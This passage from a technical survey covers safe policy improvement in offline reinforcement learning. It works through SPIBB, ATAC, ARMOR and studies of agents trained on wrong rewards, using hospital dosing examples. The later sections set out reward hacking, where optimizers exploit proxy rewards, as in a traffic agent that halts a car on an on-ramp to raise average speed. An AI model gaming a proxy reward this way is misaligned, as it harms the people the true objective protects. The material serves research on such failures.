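The figure of about 8 million records per pair given earlier, for a program that simply optimizes in the estimated model, comes from the formula

N = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

For the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, which gives a threshold of about 8.2 million. SPIBB's theorem has 32 in place of 8, so its threshold would be about 32.8 million before accounting for the estimated gain, but its guarantee still holds when some pairs fall below the threshold.

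The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. At 20, the first term of ζ on this grid is about 128, but no policy can lose more than 0.4, because the baseline's return is 0.4 and no return is below 0. Lowering the first term to 0.4 would take about 2 million records per pair. The largest datasets had 10,000 trajectories, or roughly 2,000 records per pair on average.

The proof shows that copying the baseline controls the error and that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_min. The evidence that a threshold of 10 or 20 is safe comes entirely from simulations.

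### The grid and the random problems

Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times, drawing a new dataset each time. They report the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 percent, which shows how bad the failures were. On the grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time.

Optimizing in the estimated model improved on the baseline's 0.4 on average, but stayed well below the best possible 0.6 and sometimes got worse with more data. Its worst runs were very poor, even on some very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a big dataset has only one or two examples of them, and the program then bases its plan on a chance result. Both SPIBB versions did much better. The variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs. The version with the guarantee did slightly worse, and fell a little below the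 baseline with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories.

Three rival methods had trouble for different reasons:

- **Robust MDPs.** The maximin policies stayed in the middle of the grid, as described earlier. The uncertainty set allows a rarely observed action to have a reward well below zero, which would explain why a known reward of zero in the middle looked better than a trip through unfamiliar squares near the goal. With its safety test switched on, the method returned the baseline for every dataset under 50,000 trajectories.
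- **Importance-sampling tests.** The best compromise between average return and safety came at a confidence of only 10 percent, where a cautious user would ask for 95. Even then the tests were more conservative than SPIBB on small datasets and stayed far from the best return on large ones.
- **Reward penalties.** Petrik and colleagues also proposed the reward-adjusted MDP, which subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from the reward of each action, where N(s, a) is the number of records. The theory gives a κ of about 100 for this grid, but the method worked well only at 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like unrestricted optimization, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal.

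SPIBB's proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a random policy collected them instead, both versions still outperformed the competing algorithms, but neither was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The version with the guarantee now did slightly better than the variant. The variant had benefited from the baseline taking good actions more often than bad ones, which meant that a rare action was probably bad. When the data are collected at random, an action's rarity doesn't indicate whether it is bad.

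The second benchmark generates a new problem for each run, with 50 states, 4 actions and a reward in the state that is hardest to reach. The researchers also varied the quality of the baseline, from a random policy to the best one. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to best, unrestricted optimization and the reward penalty did best, both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it kept copying a policy that almost any change would improve.

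With a strong baseline, nine tenths of the way from the random policy to the best one, the variant had the best average, and only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1 percent of runs. Even they sometimes lost about half as much as the best policy could have gained over the baseline, or about 5 percent of the distance from the random policy to the best one. Laroche and colleagues say the theory predicts this loss, since the guarantee allows a shortfall of ζ. But at a threshold of 10 the theorem allows any loss, so the result doesn't test it.

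### The helicopter

Counting is impossible when states are continuous, because no state occurs twice. For a simulated helicopter, whose state is its position and speed in two dimensions, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Each recorded use of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to it, depending on how close its state was to the current one. They added the copying rule to DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of actions with a neural network. The helicopter receives a reward of −1 if it goes too fast, and otherwise between −1 and 10 depending on how close it lands to a target corner.

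Over 300 runs, ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs had the lowest possible score. With the copying rule, the average score beat the baseline's at every threshold from 1 upward, and the average of the worst tenth beat the baseline's from 8 upward. When the researchers made the helicopter's movements more random, the method still improved on the baseline. With less randomness, the baseline became better, which left less to gain. No theorem covers this version, because the pseudo-counts and the network's values are approximations.

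### Soft limits and a faulty proof

Under SPIBB, an action with 19 records and a threshold of 20 can't change at all, while one with 21 records can change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cutoff with an error budget in each state:

sum over a of e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is the estimated error for the state-action pair, which is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), and ε is the budget. Changing the probability of an action that appears often in the data uses little of the budget.

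Suppose e is 0.1 for the two common actions in the dosing table and 0.5 for the two rare ones, and that the budget is 0.2. The best policy within this budget never chooses stopping or holding, and it raises the probability of the small increase from 0.3 to 0.65 and of the large increase from 0.2 to 0.35. Its average estimated value is 3.35, compared with 3.0 for SPIBB. Unlike both SPIBB versions, Soft-SPIBB can make a rare action more likely.

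Conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO also limit changes to a policy, but their limits don't depend on how much data supports each change. Nadjahi and colleagues point out that, on a fixed dataset, limiting the distance from the original baseline in this way would be too cautious. If the limit applied to the distance from the latest policy instead, repeated updates would reach the same policy as unrestricted optimization.

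On random problems with a strong baseline, the soft method beat both SPIBB versions on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task, where the worst tenth of its runs averaged higher than the baseline did overall.

Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed that the method was provably safe, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* that it is not. One of the two theorems behind the claim covers only policies whose actions have at least as high an average estimated value as the baseline's in every state, and the algorithm doesn't enforce this. The other assumes that the error at the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the error at the current step.

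A simple case violates that assumption. Suppose a dose increase is equally likely to leave glucose in range or too low. Each of these two states then has about half as many records as the increase itself, so its error is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. Two equally likely outcomes violate it whenever γ is above 0.71. On the random problems from the 2019 paper, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

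They also found that the original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent observations, to values calculated from the estimated model. Their corrected algorithm instead averages the returns that followed each action in the records. It also adds the missing condition that, in every state, the new policy's actions must have an average recorded return at least as high as the baseline's. If the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest return possible for a single trajectory.

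This bound has no 2^|S| term, but it still requires a lot of data. On the 25-square grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 requires ε = 0.005. With 1,000 records of each action, the program could then shift only about 2 percent of the probability in a state from one action to another. Shifting all of it would take about 2.7 million records of each action. The settings that performed best in the benchmarks were δ = 1 with ε = 1 or 2, but the theorem gives no guarantee at δ = 1 because it then holds with probability at least zero.

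An extended version, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), tested the provably safe methods with settings that make their bounds meaningful. Some needed huge amounts of data to produce a good policy with those settings.

### Penalties or restrictions

Scholl and colleagues divide SPI methods into those that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as the reward penalty, and those that restrict which policies the program may choose, such as SPIBB. They compared nine methods over 10,000 runs on the random problems and on the Wet Chicken benchmark, in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over.

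The reward penalty had the best average on Wet Chicken and was among the two best on the random problems with 20 or more trajectories. In the worst 1 percent of runs, the restricting methods did best on Wet Chicken, and on the random problems when data were scarce. DUIPI, a more elaborate penalty based on the estimated variance of each value, did very badly in the worst runs with fewer than 100 trajectories but beat every other method with more. A hospital that makes the change only once has reason to care more about the worst runs than the average.

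Methods that restrict the policy were also easier to tune than the reward penalty. The penalty's best κ was 40 times as large on Wet Chicken (2) as on the random problems (0.05), while the best SPIBB threshold was 7 on Wet Chicken and 10 on the random problems. This matters in offline learning because a hospital, for example, can't try several settings on patients and keep the one that works. The best method in the SPIBB family was a soft version that counts only increases in the probability of uncertain actions against the budget. Like the SPIBB variant that can drop rare actions, it has no proof of safety.

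### When nobody recorded the baseline

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them, and clinicians don't write theirs down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed frequencies instead. If clinicians raised the dose for 30 of 120 patients in some state, the estimated baseline raises it with probability 0.25. The new policy still has a guarantee relative to the true baseline, but the allowed shortfall grows by

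2R/(1 − γ) × √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n)

where R is the largest reward per step, n is the number of trajectories and δ′ is an extra allowance for failure, which adds 2δ′ to δ. No setting of the algorithm can reduce this term. If one could, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an excellent policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

On the 25-square grid with 10,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.025, the extra term is about 5 if no return is above 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. The practical results were much better. On the random problems, the estimated baseline did slightly worse than the true one on small datasets, but SPIBB and the soft method had slightly higher averages when they used the estimated baseline.

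The helicopter results show more of a drawback. For 1,000 datasets of each size, the table gives the share of runs that beat the baseline's average, the average return, and the return that 99 percent of runs exceeded. In this experiment, a neural network trained on the records estimates the baseline.

| Method | Beat baseline (3,000 records) | Average (3,000) | Beat baseline (10,000 records) | Average (10,000) | 1st percentile (10,000) |
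|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

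With 10,000 records, the reward penalty had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its bad runs were far worse. With 3,000 records, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did worse than the true baseline, which represents the clinicians, in about 42 percent of runs. The estimated baseline averaged only 1.47 at that size, so even copying it meant doing worse than the true baseline. The thresholds were 3 for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller ones.

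### Fewer records for the same bound

Most of the 25.6 in the grid's threshold comes from the term 2^|S|, which covers the possibility that an action can lead to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by splitting each transition into a chain of yes-or-no steps. Instead of asking which of 25 states comes next, the analysis asks whether it is state 1, then, if not, whether it is state 2, and so on. Every step has only two outcomes, and the chain has the same probabilities and returns as the original problem. The split exists only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. The threshold becomes

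N = 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

For the 25-square grid, the new threshold is about 18 million records per pair instead of 32.8 million. The reduction is greater for larger problems, because the old threshold grows in proportion to the number of states and the new one only with the logarithm of that number. With 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the old threshold is about 100 million records for 100 states and 900 million for 1,000 states, while the new one is 21 million and 27 million. A second bound, which calculates the error of each two-outcome step more exactly, is even lower. Wienhöft and colleagues still report that 100 states require more than 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

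In their experiments, they took an ordinary SPIBB threshold, calculated the ζ it implies, and found the smaller thresholds that give the same ζ under the new bounds. In 1,000 runs on the grid with the sharper bound, the new policy began to beat the baseline with about half as much data, and the pattern was similar on two other problems. However, the ζ shared by the methods in these tests is far larger than any possible loss, so the experiments mainly show that SPIBB also works with a lower threshold, such as about 11 instead of 20 on the grid.

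*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* also finds its threshold through a binary search over a bound of this kind, but it uses knowledge about how transition probabilities depend on each other. If a hospital knows that a dose increase works equally often in two groups of patients, it can estimate one probability from both groups' records, so neither group needs to reach the threshold alone.

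### Caution that depends on the data

SPIBB restricts the policy separately for each state-action pair, so a hospital can keep its present practice for the few patients with kidney failure and optimize the dose for everyone else. The restrictions disappear as records accumulate, whatever the reward measures.

In the example from the discussion of quantilizers, clinicians follow the present rule b for 60 percent of patients, the cautious revision a1 for 39 percent and the aggressive rule a2 for 1 percent. The hospital optimizes R1, although R3 may be what matters. Its threshold is 20 records, and its estimates of R1 are accurate.

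| Policy | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.46 | −1.69 |
| SPIBB with 1,000 patients | 6.06 | −1.09 |
| SPIBB with 10,000 patients | 12 | −10 |

With 1,000 patients, a2 has about 10 records, so SPIBB keeps it at 1 percent and moves everyone else to a1. This happens to be better under R3 too. With 10,000 patients, a2 has about 100 records, and SPIBB gives it to everyone. The extra records make the hospital more certain of a2's score under R1, but they give the hospital no evidence about whether R1 is the right score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give a2 to at most 10 percent of patients in either case.

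If the hospital can list several candidate reward functions, it can require the new policy to do no worse than the baseline on each. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) adds this requirement to the soft method. In every state, the new policy's actions must have an average advantage over the baseline of at least zero under every reward function, according to the estimated model. This resembles Bewley's unanimity rule, applied one state at a time.

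Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients maximizes R1 on condition that R3 doesn't fall below the clinicians' −1.69, and that the error budget is large enough not to matter. The best policy gives a2 to about 7.7 percent of patients and a1 to the rest, for an R1 of 6.46. That prevents the loss of 8.31 under R3, but it still gives a2, the aggressive rule, to more than seven times as many patients as the clinicians did. The condition allows this because a1 is better than b under R3, and that improvement offsets the loss from giving a2 to more patients.

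*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines SPI with a shield, a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. A shield could rule out a dose likely to cause severe low glucose even if that dose has the highest reward and appears in thousands of records. The hospital would have to specify in advance which states are unsafe.

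## From 2022: comparing with the data-collecting policy in offline learning

SPIBB counts records to decide when to copy the baseline, which works only if states repeat. In larger problems, a neural network has to estimate the value of each action, and newer methods train that network to give cautious estimates.

### Why networks overestimate untried actions

A critic is a network f(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The program fits it to the records by moving f(s, a) toward the target

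r + γ f(s′, π)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and f(s′, π) is the critic's average estimate for the actions that π would take there. If clinicians never took those actions, no record corrects the estimate, which may be too high or too low. The program then changes the policy to favor the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to pick the ones that are too high. Through the target, the error also spreads to actions that do appear in the records. If the estimates that π relies on are too high by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the value of a recorded action can be too high by 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 9.9.

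A program that interacts with its environment would try the overestimated action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but an offline program can't try the action. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the underlying problem, the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the data, the key challenge of the field.

### Absolute and relative pessimism

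Offline learning methods usually lower their value estimates where data are scarce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from the target, where Γ is large for actions with few records. Researchers call this absolute pessimism because it cautiously estimates a policy's own return. It resembles maximin and can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data.

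Suppose clinicians gave dose A, which succeeds 40 percent of the time, to 500 of 1,000 similar patients. They split the other 500 evenly among 50 other doses, each of which succeeds 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that the recorded success rates match the true rates, and that the margin of error for a dose with n records is 1/√n. The lower limit on the success rate is then 35.5 percent for dose A and 28.4 percent for each of the others. Absolute pessimism therefore gives everyone dose A, and the overall success rate falls from 50 to 40 percent.

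Relative pessimism takes the worst case of the difference from the data-collecting policy, called the behavior policy, which is the baseline here. Moving a patient from another dose to A could lose as much as 0.916 − 0.355 = 0.561, and moving a patient from A to another dose could lose as much as 0.445 − 0.284 = 0.161. The hospital therefore keeps its present mixture and its success rate of 0.5. It misses an improvement because the program evaluates each dose separately, although the 500 patients who got other doses did clearly better as a group.

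### The game in ATAC

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned relative pessimism into a method for neural networks, known as ATAC. It scores a policy π by

L(π, f) = average over the records of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

This is how much better the critic rates π's actions than the ones the clinicians took. For each policy, the program looks for the critic that minimizes

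L(π, f) + β × (average squared error of f against its targets)

so the critic makes π look as bad as possible relative to the clinicians while still roughly fitting the records. The program then picks the policy with the highest L against its own critic. The number β sets how closely the critic must fit the data.

A policy π that copies the clinicians' action probabilities scores 0, because the average of f(s, a) over their actions in any state then equals f(s, π), and the two terms cancel for any f. Since copying is always possible, the best policy scores at least 0.

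A score of 0 or more also means that the policy is really no worse, provided the critic can represent the true values. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma, with the two policies exchanged, gives

ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) = 1/(1 − γ) × average over π_b's states and actions of [Q(s, π) − Q(s, a)]

where Q is the true expected return under π. The records supply the states and actions but not Q. However, Q fits its targets with no error, so it is one of the critics the program could choose. The critic that minimizes the sum can only give π a lower score than Q does. L/(1 − γ) is therefore never more than the true improvement.

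For example, suppose that glucose is in range, that the clinicians always give the standard dose, for a reward of 1 per hour, and that γ = 0.8. A new policy gives an untried aggressive dose half the time and the standard dose otherwise. A critic can have values of 0 for the aggressive dose and 1.67 for the standard dose and still fit every record exactly, since 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.67) = 1.67. The new policy's score is then 0.83 − 1.67 = −0.83, which is worse than the score of 0 for copying the clinicians.

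With β = 0, the recorded rewards don't affect the critic, and the program can only imitate the data-collecting policy. Raising β gives the program more freedom to improve. In theory, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline for any β, apart from errors due to limited data and imperfect optimization. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at 0 and raising β until performance drops. Absolute pessimism has no such safe starting point, because without the fitting term its critic can give every policy the lowest possible value.

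With N records, the bound on the loss relative to the baseline grows roughly as

V/(1 − γ) × √(d/N) + βV²d/((1 − γ)N)

plus an optimization error. V is the largest possible return and d measures how many critics and policies the program can choose from. With V = 100, γ = 0.99, a million records and d = 10, the first term alone is about 32, leaving out constants. A d of 10 corresponds to only about a thousand combinations of critic and policy at δ = 0.05, and neural networks allow vastly more. The bound explains why the method should be safe, but as with SPIBB, the evidence that it is safe at realistic sizes comes from experiments.

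### Results on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated robots, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. They compared ATAC with an otherwise identical version that uses absolute pessimism. The scores are medians over 10 runs. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data from many policies, and "cloned" data partly from human demonstrations.

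| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | ATAC | Absolute version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Pen, cloned | 107.7 | 43.7 | 68.9 |

The relative version scored higher on 17 of the 24 datasets and lower on 5. On two of the three datasets that mix medium and expert data, the absolute version scored well below the policy that produced the data, as in the dosing example.

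ATAC did worse than the data-collecting policy on all eight datasets with human demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state, so no policy available to ATAC could copy them. Clinicians' decisions probably have the same property. Cheng and colleagues also chose β for each dataset by running the policies, which a hospital couldn't do without exposing patients to those policies.

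### ARMOR and its successors

ARMOR, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues discussed earlier, takes the worst case over models of the environment instead of critics and works with any baseline. The first paper on the method, *ARMOR* (2022), points out that ARMOR's guarantee, unlike ATAC's, has no term for sampling error. In ATAC, copying the clinicians scores exactly 0 only on average, because the actions in a finite dataset don't occur in exactly the proportions of the clinicians' policy. ARMOR calculates the returns of the new policy and the baseline within the same model, so copying the baseline scores 0 with any amount of data.

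ARMOR can also serve as an ordinary offline method if the user first trains a policy to imitate the data and uses it as the baseline. It then scored 101.4 on the medium hopper data, compared with ATAC's 85.6, but only 54.2 on the medium half-cheetah data, where the best other method scored 77.6. A variant without adversarial training of the model, and so without a guarantee, scored 100.4 on the medium hopper data but 82.7 on the hopper's replay data, where the full method scored 97.1. The variant still had adversarial critics, so high scores are only weak evidence that the worst case over models is what helps.

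Other researchers have applied the relative game to other problems. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to speed up learning from an expert whose goal is unknown. If the expert always turns left in a large tree of choices, a pessimistic critic gives turning right a low value, so the program doesn't have to explore every branch. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets a training method for language models as such a max-min game. The method's updates combine a critic with a term that pulls the model toward the policy that produced the data.

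### Agents trained on the wrong reward

All these guarantees assume that the recorded reward is the true one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a wrong one and trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward.

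The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. The table gives ATAC's average scores over 10 runs, measured by the true reward. "Imitation" is a policy trained to copy the data.

| Hopper data | Data-collecting policy | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
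| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium data, agents trained with a useless or reversed reward did much better than the data-collecting policy and slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, while the data-collecting policy averaged 457.

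On the random data, most of the zero reward's apparent advantage over the true reward came from removing the moments when the robot fell. Li and colleagues first removed these moments only from the data with wrong rewards. When they also removed them from the data with the true reward, the score with the true reward rose from 5.6 to 18.8.

### Pessimism and biased data

Li and colleagues attribute the results to pessimism combined with a bias in how people collect data. A pessimistic program assigns very low values to situations outside the data, so it learns to stay within the data over the long term. They call this a survival instinct. In their version of ATAC, when no reward is below −1 and γ is 0.99, a critic's target can be as low as −200. Staying within the data gives a discounted total of at least −100, even if every step earns −1, so leaving can look worse than staying whatever the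 rewards in the data are.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward without leaving the data. When the falls are removed from the hopper data, a policy that falls leaves the data, so a policy can stay inside only by remaining upright, even if the reward penalizes that.

Staying inside the data is useful only if policies that do so are also good under the true reward. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. They measure it by the worst true return among policies that stay within the data and are nearly optimal for the wrong reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method trained on a wrong reward learns a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward if this bias is strong and the data cover the actions of an optimal policy.

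One source of the bias is that bad attempts end early. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. They cut short every recorded attempt that touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic method found the key under all three wrong rewards, but imitation failed. Imitation copies each action separately, so it can follow a recorded path to the point where the record stops, whereas the pessimistic method plans ahead to avoid that point. Data from an optimal policy are also biased in this sense, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data.

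The theory also suggests avoiding listed dangers by deleting the unsafe records and training on the rest. Li and colleagues did this on 16 simulated navigation datasets. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of them, compared with 7 for the best specialized method on each dataset. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, however, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

### Where the effect fails

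The hopper's replay data come from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. On these data, the reversed reward cut ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so bad attempts don't end early, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the half-cheetah data that mix medium and expert behavior, scores fell as the reward moved further from the true one.

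The effect also depends on the method. CQL, which lowers the estimated values of untried actions, scored 81.4 on the medium data for a two-legged walker with the true reward, but 2.0 with the zero reward and 14.5 with the reversed one. ATAC and its absolute version were both more robust, so the effect does not require relative pessimism.

Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by running the agents and measuring their true scores, so the true reward still influenced the results. The tuning was also unreliable because it used only two runs per setting. On one hopper dataset with random rewards, the absolute version averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 over the ten final runs.

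More varied data can help when the reward is right. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained programs to schedule jobs on machines and found that data from random schedules could be better than data from good ones, because the random schedules showed the results of more actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective or the data lacked complete schedules. A hospital that doesn't trust its reward may therefore be safer with less varied records.

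### Protection that comes from the dataset

In the first dosing example, suppose the hospital optimizes R1, which ignores most of the harm of low glucose. If clinicians always stepped in before glucose became dangerously low, the records contain no such episodes, and a sufficiently pessimistic program avoids them even though R1 penalizes them little. But if some patients received the aggressive rule a2 and the records include their episodes of low glucose, the data cover a2, and the program can give it to everyone, as SPIBB does in the example with 10,000 patients.

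The same mechanism preserves mistakes in the data. If clinicians rarely gave an effective dose to one group of patients, a pessimistic program will tend to avoid it for them too. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the data with a better reward can't easily correct this bias.

To measure how much a dataset protects against a wrong reward, they propose training on each of the three wrong rewards and dividing the best possible score by how far the worst result falls below it. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.9 for the replay data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a related check, training on a zero reward to see whether a dataset can distinguish good reward models from bad ones. Both checks score policies by the true reward, so they work in a simulator but not for a hospital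 that has only a proxy for it.

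## From 2022: what the guarantee covers when the reward is only a proxy

A hospital that has only a proxy can still run any of the methods described so far, and their guarantees will hold for the proxy. A simple identity shows what this means for the true reward:

change in true return = change in proxy return − change in the gap

Safe policy improvement methods put a lower limit on the change in proxy return, but they don't limit the change in the gap, which is the proxy return minus the true return.

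In the earlier glucose example, the new policy raises the dose three times as often as the baseline when glucose is high, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each hour in range. Suppose each raise lowers the expected true reward by 6, because it sometimes causes harm that the glucose readings miss.

| | Baseline | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return | 2.5 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| Gap | 3.75 | 5.625 | +1.875 |
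| True return | −1.25 | −1.875 | −0.625 |

With enough records, an importance-sampling test could correctly show, at 95 percent confidence, that the new policy raises the proxy return by at least 1.2, even though patients would do worse under it.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

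The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in value and scores every room as 1 is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

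The safe cases depend on the robot having a fixed list of rooms. Suppose it can also randomize, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic half of the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy is hackable because switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

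Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure. If two such sums don't rise in exactly the same directions, some small change in the occupancy measure raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

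When the set of policies is finite, some less trivial unhackable pair of rewards always exists. In the first dosing example, R1 and R3 are unhackable if the hospital can choose only between the present rule b and the cautious revision a1, because a1 is better than b under both. Adding the aggressive rule a2 makes them hackable. An SPI program that searches over many policies is in the same situation as the hospital with all three rules.

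Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training program would move from one policy to the other. The researchers suggest studying whether a hackable proxy can be approximately safe, or safe when a program optimizes it only to a limited degree.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

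One could instead assume, as with Syed and Schapire's guarantee, that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε per step, which limits the change in the gap to 2ε/(1 − γ). In the glucose example, ε is 6 and γ is 0.8, so the limit is 60, far more than the 1.25 rise in the proxy return. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also notes that in realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

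Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers picture ordinary behavior and choose a proxy that correlates with the goal under that behavior. For example, when people are driving, higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. They therefore call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above 0, over the state-action pairs that the baseline visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the baseline.

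In the paper's traffic simulator, a program controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for commute time. The program learned to stop a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, so highway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramp never got through. Higher average speed means shorter commutes in normal driving, but not when a car blocks the ramp.

A learned proxy can have a very small average error and still fail in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error over the baseline's behavior is at most a fraction e of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − e. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one dose that clinicians choose once in 10,000 decisions. The model scores that dose 5 standard deviations above the baseline's average, but its true reward is 5 standard deviations below. The mean squared error is 10²/10,000,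 or 1 percent of the variance, so r is at least 0.99. But a program that maximizes the model's score will always give that dose if nothing else scores higher, and patients will do 5 standard deviations worse than under the baseline.

### A lower limit on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues measure a policy by its average reward, which is its return multiplied by 1 − γ. Let g be the standardized proxy gain, meaning the rise in the average proxy reward divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. If σ is the true reward's standard deviation under the baseline, they prove that

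(gain in average true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It equals the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

The proof rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the baseline, this difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the baseline to the new policy changes its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That change equals g minus r times the standardized true gain, so rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

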